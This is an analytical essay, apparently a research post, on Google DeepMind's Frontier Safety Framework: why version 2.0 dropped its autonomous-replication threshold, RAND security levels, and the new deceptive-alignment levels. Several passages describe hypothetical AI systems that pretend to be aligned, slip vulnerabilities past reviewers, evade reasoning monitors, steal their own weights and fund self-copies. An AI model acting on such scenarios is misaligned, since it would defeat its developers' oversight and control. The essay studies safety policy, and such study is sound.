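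The security scale probably mattered more for a self-copying model, because Google can't close the account of a copy that runs on stolen weights. DeepMind warned that anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards and use any dangerous capability it has. Level 2 on the deployment scale tolerates a small number of incidents, which is reasonable when each does limited damage but would make little sense for stolen weights, because a single theft could start a population of copies.

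DeepMind did not say which of these levels Autonomy level 1, or any other CCL, would require. The "level 1" in the name was unrelated to level 1 on either scale. DeepMind said it would match levels to CCLs later, as it learned more about the risks and how people would use its models. Until then, it would write a response plan after a model passed the tests.

DeepMind's general rule about pausing if safeguards were not ready covered any model that might reach a CCL "without appropriate security mitigations". For autonomy, this rule gave little guidance, because DeepMind had not said which mitigations would be appropriate. A manager who thought security level 1 was enough and a safety researcher who wanted level 4 could both have claimed to be following the framework.

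OpenAI's policy was firmer on the same capability. According to the extracts in METR's comparison, a model that could survive and replicate profitably would count as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would have to use safeguards to reduce the risk to "high" before developing the model further, except to make it safer, and to "medium" before deploying it. OpenAI did not list the exact safeguards either, and it would judge its own success, but its employees and outsiders at least knew in advance what the company was not supposed to do.

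### Plans or commitments

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the framework contained no commitments. DeepMind often used the word "aim" and never "commit". Apart from the promise of regular tests, Stein-Perlman thought the framework was too imprecise for DeepMind to commit to, because it did not specify which results would lead to which safeguards. DeepMind also did not promise to publish test results or to announce when a model reached a threshold. It said only that it was exploring how to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" and involve independent outsiders.

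Other readers took the same text as a promise. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* described DeepMind as promising to halt development if safeguards were not ready, though it agreed overall that the document was weak and unambitious. METR, which DeepMind thanked for its expert help with the framework, described the policies of all three companies as "detailed public commitments". Stein-Perlman was right about the wording, since DeepMind called the framework exploratory and a pause was only one of the options it allowed itself.

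In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, DeepMind researchers Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called the criticism accurate, explaining that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to evolve. They argued that what ultimately mattered was whether the company did the work. It had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, and they thought the results were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

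One commenter on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* objected that an unspecified response to a failed safety test was "a baseline of zero". The commenter argued that the immaturity of the science was a reason for more caution, and that a developer should be able to state exactly what would make it stop.

I think Shah, Farquhar and Dragan have the better case for the models of 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro had not completed any replication challenges, so a detailed plan for Autonomy level 1 would have changed nothing that year. But they don't answer the reader's objection, which is about what happens when a model passes the tests. Running tests costs a company little while its models keep failing them. An advance commitment becomes useful when a model passes and a delay would be expensive, and DeepMind's record with weaker models is poor evidence of what it would do then.

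On a narrower point, Stein-Perlman asked whether "deployment" included internal use, since much of the risk might come from a laboratory using AI to develop more AI. DeepMind's reply, which Stein-Perlman attributed to "Rohin" (evidently Rohin Shah, who had helped develop the framework), was that the word meant external release unless otherwise stated. The reply also cited the internal monitoring at deployment level 2 and added that many of the CCLs would require the company to think about internal use.

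Stein-Perlman replied that this monitoring seemed aimed at employees who might misuse a model, whereas the greater worry was a model that schemed and escaped while working for its developer. DeepMind's side agreed, explaining that the deployment safeguards covered only misuse because the whole framework did. This left a serious gap for autonomy, because a model doing research inside Google would already be close to its own weights and to many chips. It might be better placed to start copies of itself than a model that a criminal could reach only through a chat window.

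DeepMind conceded less on security. Stein-Perlman had assumed that Google was already at level 2 or 3 and was disappointed to see level 0 described as the status quo. DeepMind replied that the table focused on access to weights and left out much of what Google already did. For example, Google already had a programme against insider threats and used advanced red-teaming, both of which RAND listed among the measures for its level 3. This suggests that Google's security was better than level 0 implies, but outsiders could not check this.

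Stein-Perlman suspected that DeepMind had rushed the document out before the Seoul summit, and had heard that the safety team had more detailed plans. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote later in 2024 that matching CCLs to safeguards was a high priority for them. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 the following February and listed recommended security levels for the CCLs first among its changes. That version also removed Autonomy level 1, which therefore never received a recommended security level.

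## The removal in February 2025 and the misuse argument for it

Google DeepMind explained the removal of the Autonomy domain in a three-sentence footnote, the ninth in version 2.0, attached to a column heading in the table of misuse thresholds. On misalignment, the company wrote that "most of the advanced risk" the Autonomy threshold had captured now fell under a new section on AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. On misuse, its threat models suggested that "no heightened deployment mitigations would be necessary" and that security at about SL 2, the second of RAND's five levels, would be adequate.

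A threat model describes who might cause a harm and by what steps. DeepMind did not describe its threat models for autonomy in version 2.0, so readers cannot see the reasoning behind its conclusion about misuse.

Version 1.0 had treated autonomy purely as a misuse risk. By moving "most" of the risk to the misalignment section, DeepMind in effect accepted the 2024 objection that a model's own aims were a large part of the worry. DeepMind did not describe the remaining risk, but it presumably consists of people misusing a self-copying model. The case for dropping the threshold altogether, and not just reclassifying it, therefore depends on the misuse argument.

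### A change that was easy to miss

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists three key updates: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment mitigations, and an approach to deceptive alignment. DeepMind did not mention the removal anywhere in the post. Less than nine months earlier, Google DeepMind (2024) had launched the framework with autonomy first in its list of four domains.

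Counting the thresholds would not have revealed the removal either. Both versions have seven, because DeepMind added two deceptive alignment levels and dropped Autonomy level 1 and one of the two biology levels. The dropped biology level covered helping experts develop new threats. DeepMind gave no specific explanation for dropping it, but was fairly open about autonomy by comparison.

Semafor's report that day drew on interviews with two DeepMind executives but did not mention the removal. One of them, general counsel Tom Lue, said the company's safety tests had to evolve because agents were emerging that use more tools and can take on more delegated work. It is odd that this reasoning appeared on the day DeepMind dropped its Autonomy domain.

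Later readers could miss the change too. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, leaves out the footnotes, so people who read the framework there will not learn that a domain was removed. METR's March 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies listed DeepMind's threat models as cyberattack, machine learning R&D, deceptive alignment and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and did not mention that autonomy had once been among them. METR now counted autonomous replication as a capability that only some policies covered, including those of OpenAI and Magic, a company developing AI models for coding.

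DeepMind thanked METR and the UK government's AI institute, both of which test models for this ability, for their input on version 2.0. It did not report what either thought of the removal. At least one commentator noticed within days that autonomy was missing, and wanted DeepMind to at least test for the threshold and think hard about the implications if a model crossed it. Otherwise the removal seems to have drawn little public comment.

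### What SL 2 is meant to stop

The security half of the footnote relies on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (2024) on preventing the theft of AI companies' models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and each security level is the protection needed to stop the corresponding class. RAND illustrates each class with a rough team size, duration and budget for a single operation.

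| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL 2 | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL 3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but access |
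| SL 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At SL 2 a company applies standard security practices thoroughly. It stores weights only on servers, encrypts them when moving them, requires hardware security keys for sensitive access, and tracks copies across its network. It also has outsiders review its security and pays people who report flaws. But SL 2 does not cover threats from the company's own staff, even though RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

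RAND's estimates suggest how much more capable SL 3 attackers are than SL 2 attackers. Its experts estimated the chance that a single operation using each kind of attack would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. For bribing someone at the company, the estimate was at most 20% for the opportunistic professionals of SL 2 and 60% to 80% for the strongest attackers in the SL 3 class. For finding and exploiting an unreported software flaw, the estimates were 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, respectively. These are the chances of completing one step of a theft, so the chance of stealing the weights would be lower.

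Google DeepMind adopted the principles behind these levels but not RAND's lists of measures. This is reasonable, since RAND warns against treating the lists as a standard. But it means that being "generally aligned" with SL 2 is a claim about which attackers a company could stop, and outsiders have no checklist for testing it.

SL 2 is also a modest requirement. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind compared the first step above its status quo to level 3 in RAND's 2023 draft of the scale, so a model that needed only SL 2 would apparently have required no security beyond the status quo. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, guessed that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL 2 and moving towards SL 3. Google already had some level 3 measures in May 2024, according to DeepMind's reply to *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*.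 In the footnote, DeepMind therefore effectively judged that Google would need to do little or nothing new to address the misuse of a self-copying model.

### A reconstruction of the misuse argument

DeepMind has not published its threat models for autonomy, but the framework's definitions suggest what they might be. This is a reconstruction, and DeepMind may have reasoned differently.

Misuse, as Google DeepMind defines it, can involve either a deployed model or a stolen one. If a criminal who wants a population of self-copying agents uses the model through Google's service, the model runs on Google's machines and the criminal receives only its output. The criminal does not have the weights, and normally the model can't access them either, so however good it is at renting servers, it has no copy of itself to put on them. Magic's threshold, which METR quotes, makes access to the weights an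 explicit condition. It covers a model that, "if given access to its own weights and prompted to do so", could keep itself running through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on any number of replicas.

The criminal could instead steal the weights. Filters and safety training are then of little use, so the only question is how strong Google's security should be. SL 2 should stop most poor or unskilled thieves, who would gain the most from a model that earns enough to cover its own running costs. The thieves it can't stop have the money and expertise to rent servers and start the copies themselves, so a model that did this for them would add little.

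If this is right, extra deployment mitigations would guard against something that users of the service can't do, and security beyond SL 2 would deny attackers a convenience they could manage without.

### Misuse through Google's service

Google DeepMind recommended SL 2 for its CBRN threshold and both cyber thresholds, and it kept all three, so the need for only SL 2 cannot explain why the autonomy threshold was the one removed. Only the two research thresholds received higher levels. The misuse argument for removal therefore depends on the claim that autonomy needs no heightened deployment mitigations.

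That claim sets autonomy apart from every threshold in the misuse table. Under version 2.0, when a model reaches a CCL, DeepMind develops safeguards for that capability and writes a safety case, which a governance body must judge adequate before general release. DeepMind said in the announcement that it believed all critical capabilities warranted this process. If Autonomy level 1 had stayed in the table, DeepMind would have had to apply the process to a capability it believed did not need it.

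Google can plausibly justify treating autonomy differently from biology. If a model gives someone instructions for making a weapon, closing the account doesn't take them back, but an agent running on Google's service stops when Google cuts it off. Self-copying AI is so worrying because nobody can shut it down that way. Cyberattacks fall between the two, since an agent can delete a company's records in an afternoon and closing the account doesn't undo the damage.

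The weakness is that a population of agents could grow without having the weights. An agent could spend its earnings on more use of Google's service instead of on rented chips. Suppose it earns $3 for every $2 it pays Google and reinvests everything. Each round would then pay for 50% more instances than the last, and after six rounds the agent could afford about 11 times as many as it started with (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4). These agents would probably fall outside the 2024 definition, but they would still be increasing what they could do without a human backer, which was the danger DeepMind had described.

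Google could stop them only if it noticed them, and they might use many accounts under different names for work that might look like ordinary business. DeepMind counts misuse detection among its deployment mitigations, so the footnote implies that Google's existing detection would be good enough. That may be true, since Google has other reasons to look for fraudulent accounts, but DeepMind gave no evidence for it in version 2.0.

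DeepMind's 2024 rationale had also covered the many other kinds of harm that an adaptable model might do. The cyber thresholds still cover some of these, such as breaking into poorly protected companies, but none of the remaining thresholds clearly covers fraud, which is one of the more obvious ways for an agent to earn the money it needs to keep running. In Meta's policy, by contrast, the catastrophic outcomes to be prevented included widespread economic damage from scams, according to METR, and one scenario was a model that ran the whole scam automatically.

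### Misuse of stolen weights

SL 2 is meant to stop an operation by one person with about $10,000, not the "well-equipped bad actors" Google DeepMind warned about in version 1.0. A crime syndicate of the kind RAND describes has ten professionals and up to $1 million. DeepMind did not explain in version 2.0 why the actors it had singled out in 2024 no longer called for stronger security.

The best reply on its behalf is that these people can afford servers. At October 2026 prices, a syndicate with another $1 million to spend after the theft could rent around 60 machines with eight H100s each for a month without any help from the model. Self-copying may therefore do little to help a rich thief get started, but copies that earned more than their rent could keep running after the money was gone or the police had arrested the whole syndicate.

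The reconstruction also depends on the thief and the user of the weights being the same person. A skilled group could steal a model and sell it or post it online, where people who could never have broken into Google could get it for free. RAND reports at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. If this is the danger, the right level of security depends on the most capable likely thief, even when the person most likely to misuse the model has little money.

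Insiders are a further difficulty because an employee with no money for servers and no special talent for hacking may still have access to the weights. Such a person could steal the weights and benefit greatly from a model that funds itself, but RAND does not include this person among the threats that SL 2 addresses.

SL 2 should stop most attempts, but not all, even by the attackers it does address. If it defeated 95% of attempts and 20 opportunistic hackers tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). One success might be enough, because Google could not recall the stolen copies.

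Google DeepMind accepted similar gaps elsewhere, though it gave reasons for them. On CBRN weapons, it acknowledged that a leak could be highly damaging but thought actors with few resources were unlikely to pose much of a threat to the weights. On cyberattacks, it recognised that stolen weights could let people carry out attacks at scale. It recommended only SL 2 because defences might improve along with the models, which made the net harm of a theft unclear, and because stronger security would slow innovation more. One of the cyber thresholds concerns help for "fairly well-resourced threat actors", whom SL 2 might not keep out.

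It is unclear how far these reasons apply to autonomy. Better AI could help cloud companies recognise non-human customers, much as it helps firms find their own security flaws. But it would not remove copies of a model already running on a host that does not care who its customers are. The argument about innovation fits autonomy better, since strict controls on model weights would slow DeepMind's researchers whatever risk the controls were meant to prevent.

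Magic planned stronger security for much the same capability. Its plan, as METR quotes it, applied once the company saw evidence that its models were proficient at the threats its policy covered, including autonomous replication. Magic would then make it "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors" to steal the weights, which is closer to SL 3 and SL 4. This is weak evidence that DeepMind was wrong, because a small company gives up little by making this promise before it has such a model, but it does show that SL 2 was not the obvious choice.

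DeepMind described its recommendations as minimum levels for the whole field and said its own security might often exceed them. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework introduced a stricter standard, Security Level 2+, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Weights that Google publishes itself

The misuse argument does not fit models whose weights Google releases publicly, such as the Gemma models. Anyone can run such a model on a rented server, where Google cannot stop misuse by closing the user's account. Security measures do not help either because, as RAND observes, securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public.

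Version 2.0 allowed for open releases. Google DeepMind might adjust a recommended security level if it judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. It might also do so if a model could do nothing meaningfully different from other widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm. Both exceptions are sensible, but they apply to models that have reached a CCL. If autonomy had still been a CCL, publicly releasing a self-copying open model would presumably have required a safety case on that capability. Without that threshold, the misuse side of the framework requires no safety case unless the model has reached another CCL. Nothing in the 2024 test scores suggests that this mattered for the Gemma models of the time, which had not completed any of the replication challenges.

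### What a threshold without mitigations would do

DeepMind's strongest defence of the removal is that a CCL, by definition, marks a need for mitigation. If people could do little extra harm with a self-copying model that already had Google's ordinary safeguards, then Autonomy level 1 is not a CCL for misuse. Keeping it would mean writing safety cases for a danger the company did not believe in, taking time from work on dangers it did. This defence does not depend on the capability being harmless or distant, because it concerns only whether DeepMind would do anything differently when a model reached that level.

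But SL 2 is a mitigation. A smaller developer may not have it even if Google already does, and Google DeepMind believed its security recommendations would be effective only if the entire field applied them. In the table, it recommends SL 2 for models that automate cyberattacks and gives a rationale. It now recommends SL 2 for self-copying models only in a footnote explaining why they no longer have a row.

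A CCL also obliges a company to test its models regularly for the capability and, if a model comes close, to prepare a response plan. Under version 2.0, DeepMind's governance bodies had to approve that plan. If a model had reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aimed to tell the appropriate government authorities. None of this is required for a capability without a CCL. DeepMind could still test for replication voluntarily, as it had done two months before the framework existed, but outsiders would have less reason to expect it.

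DeepMind could have kept autonomy as a level that triggered tests and a reassessment of the risk, without fixing any safeguards in advance. Other developers were also giving replication a smaller role. By March 2025, Anthropic treated model autonomy mainly as a "checkpoint", according to METR. Later that year, OpenAI had autonomous replication among its lower-priority areas, according to *We read every lab’s safety plan so you don’t have to* (2025). A model reaches Anthropic's checkpoint when it can do a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. This is much easier than renting servers and sustaining copies on them, so the checkpoint should give earlier warning. If a model had passed a test of this kind, DeepMind would have had a reason to check the footnote's claims about misuse against a real system.

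## The deceptive alignment and research levels of version 2.0

The misuse argument is about people who would use a self-copying model to do harm. The footnote relies on the new deceptive alignment section to address a model that copies itself without human direction. In that section, Google DeepMind set two thresholds, Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2. Neither mentions copies, money or servers, so it isn't clear that they cover most of the risk in the old autonomy level.

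### What the Instrumental Reasoning levels measure

Instrumental reasoning means working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. An agent with a long task might infer, for instance, that it can't finish if someone switches it off. DeepMind is concerned that a model could reason well enough to act on such a conclusion without being caught or stopped.

A model reaches Level 1 when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting. A model might infer from the files it can see that it is running inside Google, then work out which of its commands Google logs. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A stealthy model might build a security hole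 into a program through a series of small changes that each look harmless to a reviewer.

At Level 1, DeepMind planned to use an automated monitor in high-stakes deployments to check the model's written reasoning for signs of such scheming. A model reaches Level 2 when DeepMind can't detect or rule out the danger even with monitoring, and for that level the company proposed only further research.

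The words "cannot rule out" shift the burden of proof. Autonomy level 1 described something a model could do, so someone had to show that a model could do it. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 as soon as DeepMind lacks good enough evidence that it is harmless. This rule is more cautious in principle, because a company without a reliable test has to treat the model as having reached the level. Its actual strictness depends on how much evidence is enough and what counts as "basic" oversight, and DeepMind specified neither.

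Whether a model reaches Level 2 depends on the monitor as well as on the model. DeepMind described two arguments that a developer could make for safety, either that the model is incapable of substantially undermining human control or that the monitor would catch it. The developer has to confirm the second with a "control evaluation", in which, as Shah and colleagues describe it, a red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm and sees whether the safeguards hold. The model reaches Level 2 when neither argument works any longer. A better monitor could therefore bring a model back below the level even if the model itself didn't change. That is sensible if the purpose is to know whether the safeguards work, but an outsider without access to DeepMind's monitor can't check the result.

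DeepMind called the whole section exploratory and gave no opinion on how likely the danger was. In version 3.0, it described the misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The footnote therefore moved most of the risk from an established domain of the framework to its most tentative part.

### Two meanings of deceptive alignment

The term "deceptive alignment" is older than the framework and originally had a narrower meaning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) used it for an AI system that has acquired its own goal during training and understands that training will change it if it scores badly. Such a system has a reason to behave as its developers want until the threat of modification has passed.

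Their example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. The developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and the developers can modify it only after the first or second run. If it heads for B straight away, they change its goal and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone and it can go to B in the remaining three runs. A robot that knows all this does best by pretending to want A in the first two runs.

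Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's goal has to extend beyond the next round of training. The system has to understand what the training is selecting for. And it has to expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something the system does.

Version 2.0 requires none of this. DeepMind used "deceptive alignment" for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, which would include a model that openly disabled its monitor without ever having pretended to be obedient. The 2019 concept also concerns why a model behaves well, whereas the Instrumental Reasoning levels concern only what it can do, so a model with harmless aims could reach Level 2. This makes it misleading to describe the levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively", as Google DeepMind (2025) did in a post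 that September.

Two months after version 2.0, Shah and colleagues defined deceptive alignment in terms closer to the original. In DeepMind's research plan, they apply it to an AI system that pursues a long-term goal, knows that its developers don't want it to, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. They call this the risk that concerns them most. In their example, developers reward a coding system for each software change they accept. The system learns to pursue accepted changes instead of good code, and cuts corners where reviewers are unlikely to look. Once the developers trust it with more permissions, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it release code without anyone's approval.

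DeepMind's researchers trace the danger to flawed rewards, goals that carry over badly into new situations, and better planning ability. They think better planning is very likely to come and flawed rewards are very common. They are least sure whether training would produce harmful long-term goals, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible because they had not yet observed it. The footnote therefore assigns most of the risk of self-copying to a scenario that depends on goals the researchers had never seen. That is a reason not to treat the scenario as covering every way a model might copy itself, though it is not an objection to preparing for it.

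The footnote's name for the new section, "our misalignment section", is also loose. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as any case in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and their examples include flattering users and rejecting loan applications from minority groups. The section in version 2.0 covers much less. For example, an agent that learned in training that more copies bring in more sales might openly rent servers and copy itself. Shah and colleagues could call this misalignment if it did harm, but the agent might not have the stealth that Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 requires.

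### From what a model can do to whom it can evade

The old threshold concerned what a model could do in the world, whereas the new ones concern whether it could undermine its overseers. The new approach has an advantage for misaligned models. Such a model might copy itself, sabotage safety research or plant a flaw in widely used software, and no developer can write a test for every possibility. Shah and colleagues point out that evaluations of situational awareness and stealth avoid this problem, because a model would need these abilities to pursue almost any hidden aim. If a developer can show that a model lacks them, it doesn't have to list every harm.

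The new levels also cover a model that secretly runs copies of itself in Google's own data centres, which the 2024 definition left out.

But Shah and colleagues expect models to pass these general tests earlier than tests for particular harms, so a developer "cannot ultimately rely on these arguments alone" and has to combine them with risk-specific tests. Replication is an obvious capability to test. To escape and support itself on its own earnings, a model needs situational awareness, stealth and the ability to keep copies running. The developer can rule this out by showing that the model lacks any one of them. While models lack stealth, a replication test adds little. Once a model has both situational awareness and stealth, the developer has to depend on the monitor, unless it can show that the model couldn't support itself outside.

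The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that loss of control in general would require an AI system to combine several capabilities over long periods in real environments. It is therefore useful to know which of these capabilities a system lacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists autonomous replication, separately from resistance to shutdown, among the early capabilities that researchers can track to make the risk more concrete. In version 2.0, DeepMind allowed for additional evaluations "where necessary" and expected to assess general abilities such as tool use. It could have run replication tests under either provision, but it did not promise to.

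The two new elements are also hard to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 on eight properties, with situational awareness and autonomous replication treated separately. It assessed whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would hold outside the laboratory. The evidence leaned against the models having situational awareness, but this result changed with the strictness of the grading. The studies reporting positive results could not establish whether a model that correctly described itself had worked out its situation or memorised facts about models like it.

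The evidence on replication was no better in Uuk and colleagues' review, since the only two studies reached opposite conclusions. Still, anyone can check the outcome of a replication test by seeing whether the copy on a server answers requests. The evidence on stealth is firmer than that on situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues found seven assessments of strategic deception and thought that tests of deceptive behaviour gave the most robust results in their sample, though they graded even these as weak support.

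Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a product more useful. An assistant that understands which system it is working in, for example, will do better work. This further complicates the use of situational awareness as a warning sign, because developers are trying to build some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to show that a model is safe. They don't have the same commercial reason to teach a model to rent servers for copies of itself, although the separate skills involved are useful.

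### Four cases

*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes sorting possible disasters by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", roughly a set of AI agents running without permission. It lists the AI itself, a rogue employee and an outside hacker as possible attackers, alone or in combination. Autonomy level 1 applied whoever the attacker was, because its definition described only what the model could do. Under version 2.0, whether a level applies depends on who wants the unauthorized copies of the model and how well the model can hide.

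| Case | Threshold in version 2.0 | Main obstacle to the copying |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes from its developer and rents servers for its copies | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, or Level 2 if monitoring can't catch it | A monitor that reads its reasoning |
| A thief steals the weights and sets the model to copying itself | None for the copying | Security at about SL 2 |
| A user orders an open-weight model to replicate | None for the copying | None under the framework once the weights are public |
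| A model can replicate but is poor at stealth | None for the copying | Ordinary oversight, if the model is still with its developer |

The new section best fits the case of the escaping model. To escape, the model would have to understand where it was running, gain access to its own weights and avoid attracting attention. If it planned this in its written reasoning, the monitor might detect the plan.

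However, the monitor doesn't cover a copy of the model that escapes the developer's systems. If the copy can't pay for a server, the incident may end when a free trial runs out, but otherwise the developer may never get it back. A developer needs to know which of these would happen to decide how many missed warnings it can tolerate, and the Instrumental Reasoning levels don't provide this information. DeepMind recommended a security level for every threshold in the misuse table but not for these levels, even though a model that can evade basic oversight might steal its own weights.

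A year later, the outside evaluator METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. Starting one mostly requires the abilities that the Instrumental Reasoning levels describe. Keeping it going is closer to what DeepMind meant by "sustain" in 2024, even if no copy leaves the company's data centres.

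Stolen weights fall outside the new section because the model may be doing what the thief wants, not undermining the person in charge of it. The thief can also run it without a monitor. A threshold in the misuse table would apply if the model were also dangerous in biology, hacking or AI research. The footnote lists only ordinary security as protection against the copying itself.

A misaligned model could also instigate the theft and have a human accomplice. Shah and colleagues advise combining the safeguards against misuse and misalignment in such cases. Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case that DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the framework's risk categories did not cover these combinations. Version 2.0 has this gap because such a plot calls for both monitoring of the model and stronger security against the accomplice, but DeepMind recommended stronger security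 only for research ability.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions they can no longer follow, from active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human control. Active loss of control may be intentional, as when someone tells a model to escape everyone's control. Shah and colleagues classify this as misuse because they expect the right safeguards to resemble those against terrorists who want AI's help with weapons. Those safeguards work mainly by keeping dangerous capabilities away from the wrong people, which is not possible with an open-weight model because anyone can download it.

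Even if the new section covers this case, it achieves little, because the planned safeguard is a monitor and the user decides whether to run one. The section could be read to cover it because a model that follows a user's instruction to spread and let nobody stop it would be undermining human control on purpose, and DeepMind's definition doesn't specify whose purpose it has to be. Autonomy level 1 would at least have given DeepMind a reason to test for the ability before publishing the weights.

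The hardest case for the footnote is a model that can earn money, rent servers and start copies of itself, but writes out all its plans and leaves obvious traces. It would have met the 2024 definition. Under version 2.0 it would stay below Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, because basic oversight would be enough to expose it. DeepMind could reasonably reply that such a model would never get out of Google, but this holds only while the model is on Google's machines and somebody notices in time.

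Barrett and colleagues doubt that severe harm requires much stealth. According to their review, DeepMind's safety case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. They offer two counterexamples from ordinary software, neither of which involved concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

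These accidents show that speed and access can substitute for stealth. But trusted companies with privileged access caused them, so they aren't evidence that a clumsy model could get its weights past Google's security. Knight Capital could also stop its losses once it found the fault, whereas discovering copies of a model on rented machines in several countries would be only the first step in removing them.

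A model's ability to avoid detection also depends on who is watching. A monitor at Google can read the model's reasoning, but a hosting company may see only a paying customer. A model that could never fool the monitor might therefore easily fool the hosting company. Google's oversight is a good safeguard against such a model escaping, but it wouldn't help after a theft or an open release.

### The research levels in both versions

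DeepMind kept its two thresholds for AI research in the misuse table and reworded both.

| | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 2.0, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating research | Could significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory if it used the model widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, to the point where AI progress is substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |
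| Automating research | Could fully automate AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs" | Can fully automate it "at a competitive cost" compared with people who use AI tools |
| Recommended security | None specified | SL 3 for accelerating research, SL 4 for automating it |

The change from three times to twice does not necessarily lower the bar. The old figure measures the pace of algorithmic progress, while the new one measures the pace of AI progress overall, which also depends on computing power and data. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms supply half of all progress. If their pace triples and everything else stays the same, overall progress doubles (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), so the two thresholds coincide. If algorithms supply only a third, the same tripling makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, so a model could meet the old threshold but not the new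 one. If they supply two-thirds, overall progress is about 2.3 times as fast, and the new threshold is easier to reach.

Two other changes probably matter more. First, version 2.0 has a fixed baseline, so a series of models that each add a little speed will eventually cross the threshold together. Second, the new wording includes acceleration that has already happened. This lets DeepMind measure progress as well as forecast it, but progress has to be fast for a while before anyone can be sure that its pace has doubled. A company that waited for that evidence would learn that it had crossed the threshold some time after crossing it. DeepMind's early warning evaluations are supposed to prevent this.

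For full automation, version 2.0's looser cost requirement makes the threshold easier to reach, but its comparison with staff who have AI tools makes it harder. Suppose a research programme costs $10 million with unaided staff. Under version 1.0, a model that did the same work for $9 million would hardly have qualified as costing "a fraction" of that. It might qualify under version 2.0 if the comparison were still with unaided staff. But if AI tools let the staff do the work for $5 million, the model has to come close to $5 million as well. The comparison becomes more demanding as the tools improve.

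DeepMind still used the word "autonomy" after removing the Autonomy domain, naming the automation threshold "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1". In that name, "autonomy" refers only to doing research without people, so a model could meet the threshold without ever copying itself.

### Why research ability gets stronger security

DeepMind recommended stronger security for both research levels than SL 2, which the footnote described as adequate for a self-copying model. By RAND's rough figures, the attackers that SL 4 should stop have a thousand times the budget of those that SL 2 should stop.

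Google DeepMind justified this in version 2.0 by arguing that a thief with enough computing power and a model that automates research could soon have capabilities well beyond those in the other thresholds. This might be catastrophic if nobody could defend against them. In the announcement, Google DeepMind added that uncontrolled proliferation of such abilities could make it much harder for society to manage and adapt to rapid AI progress.

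Self-copying is also a form of proliferation, but it gets a lower security level than research ability. The likely reason is that copying gives a thief more of the same model, whereas research gives the thief a better one. A thousand copies of a mediocre hacker may still fail against a well-defended bank, while a research model might eventually produce a hacker that succeeds. This is a fair reason to guard research ability more closely, though it doesn't establish that SL 2 is enough for self-copying.

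### Whether these levels would catch dangerous autonomy

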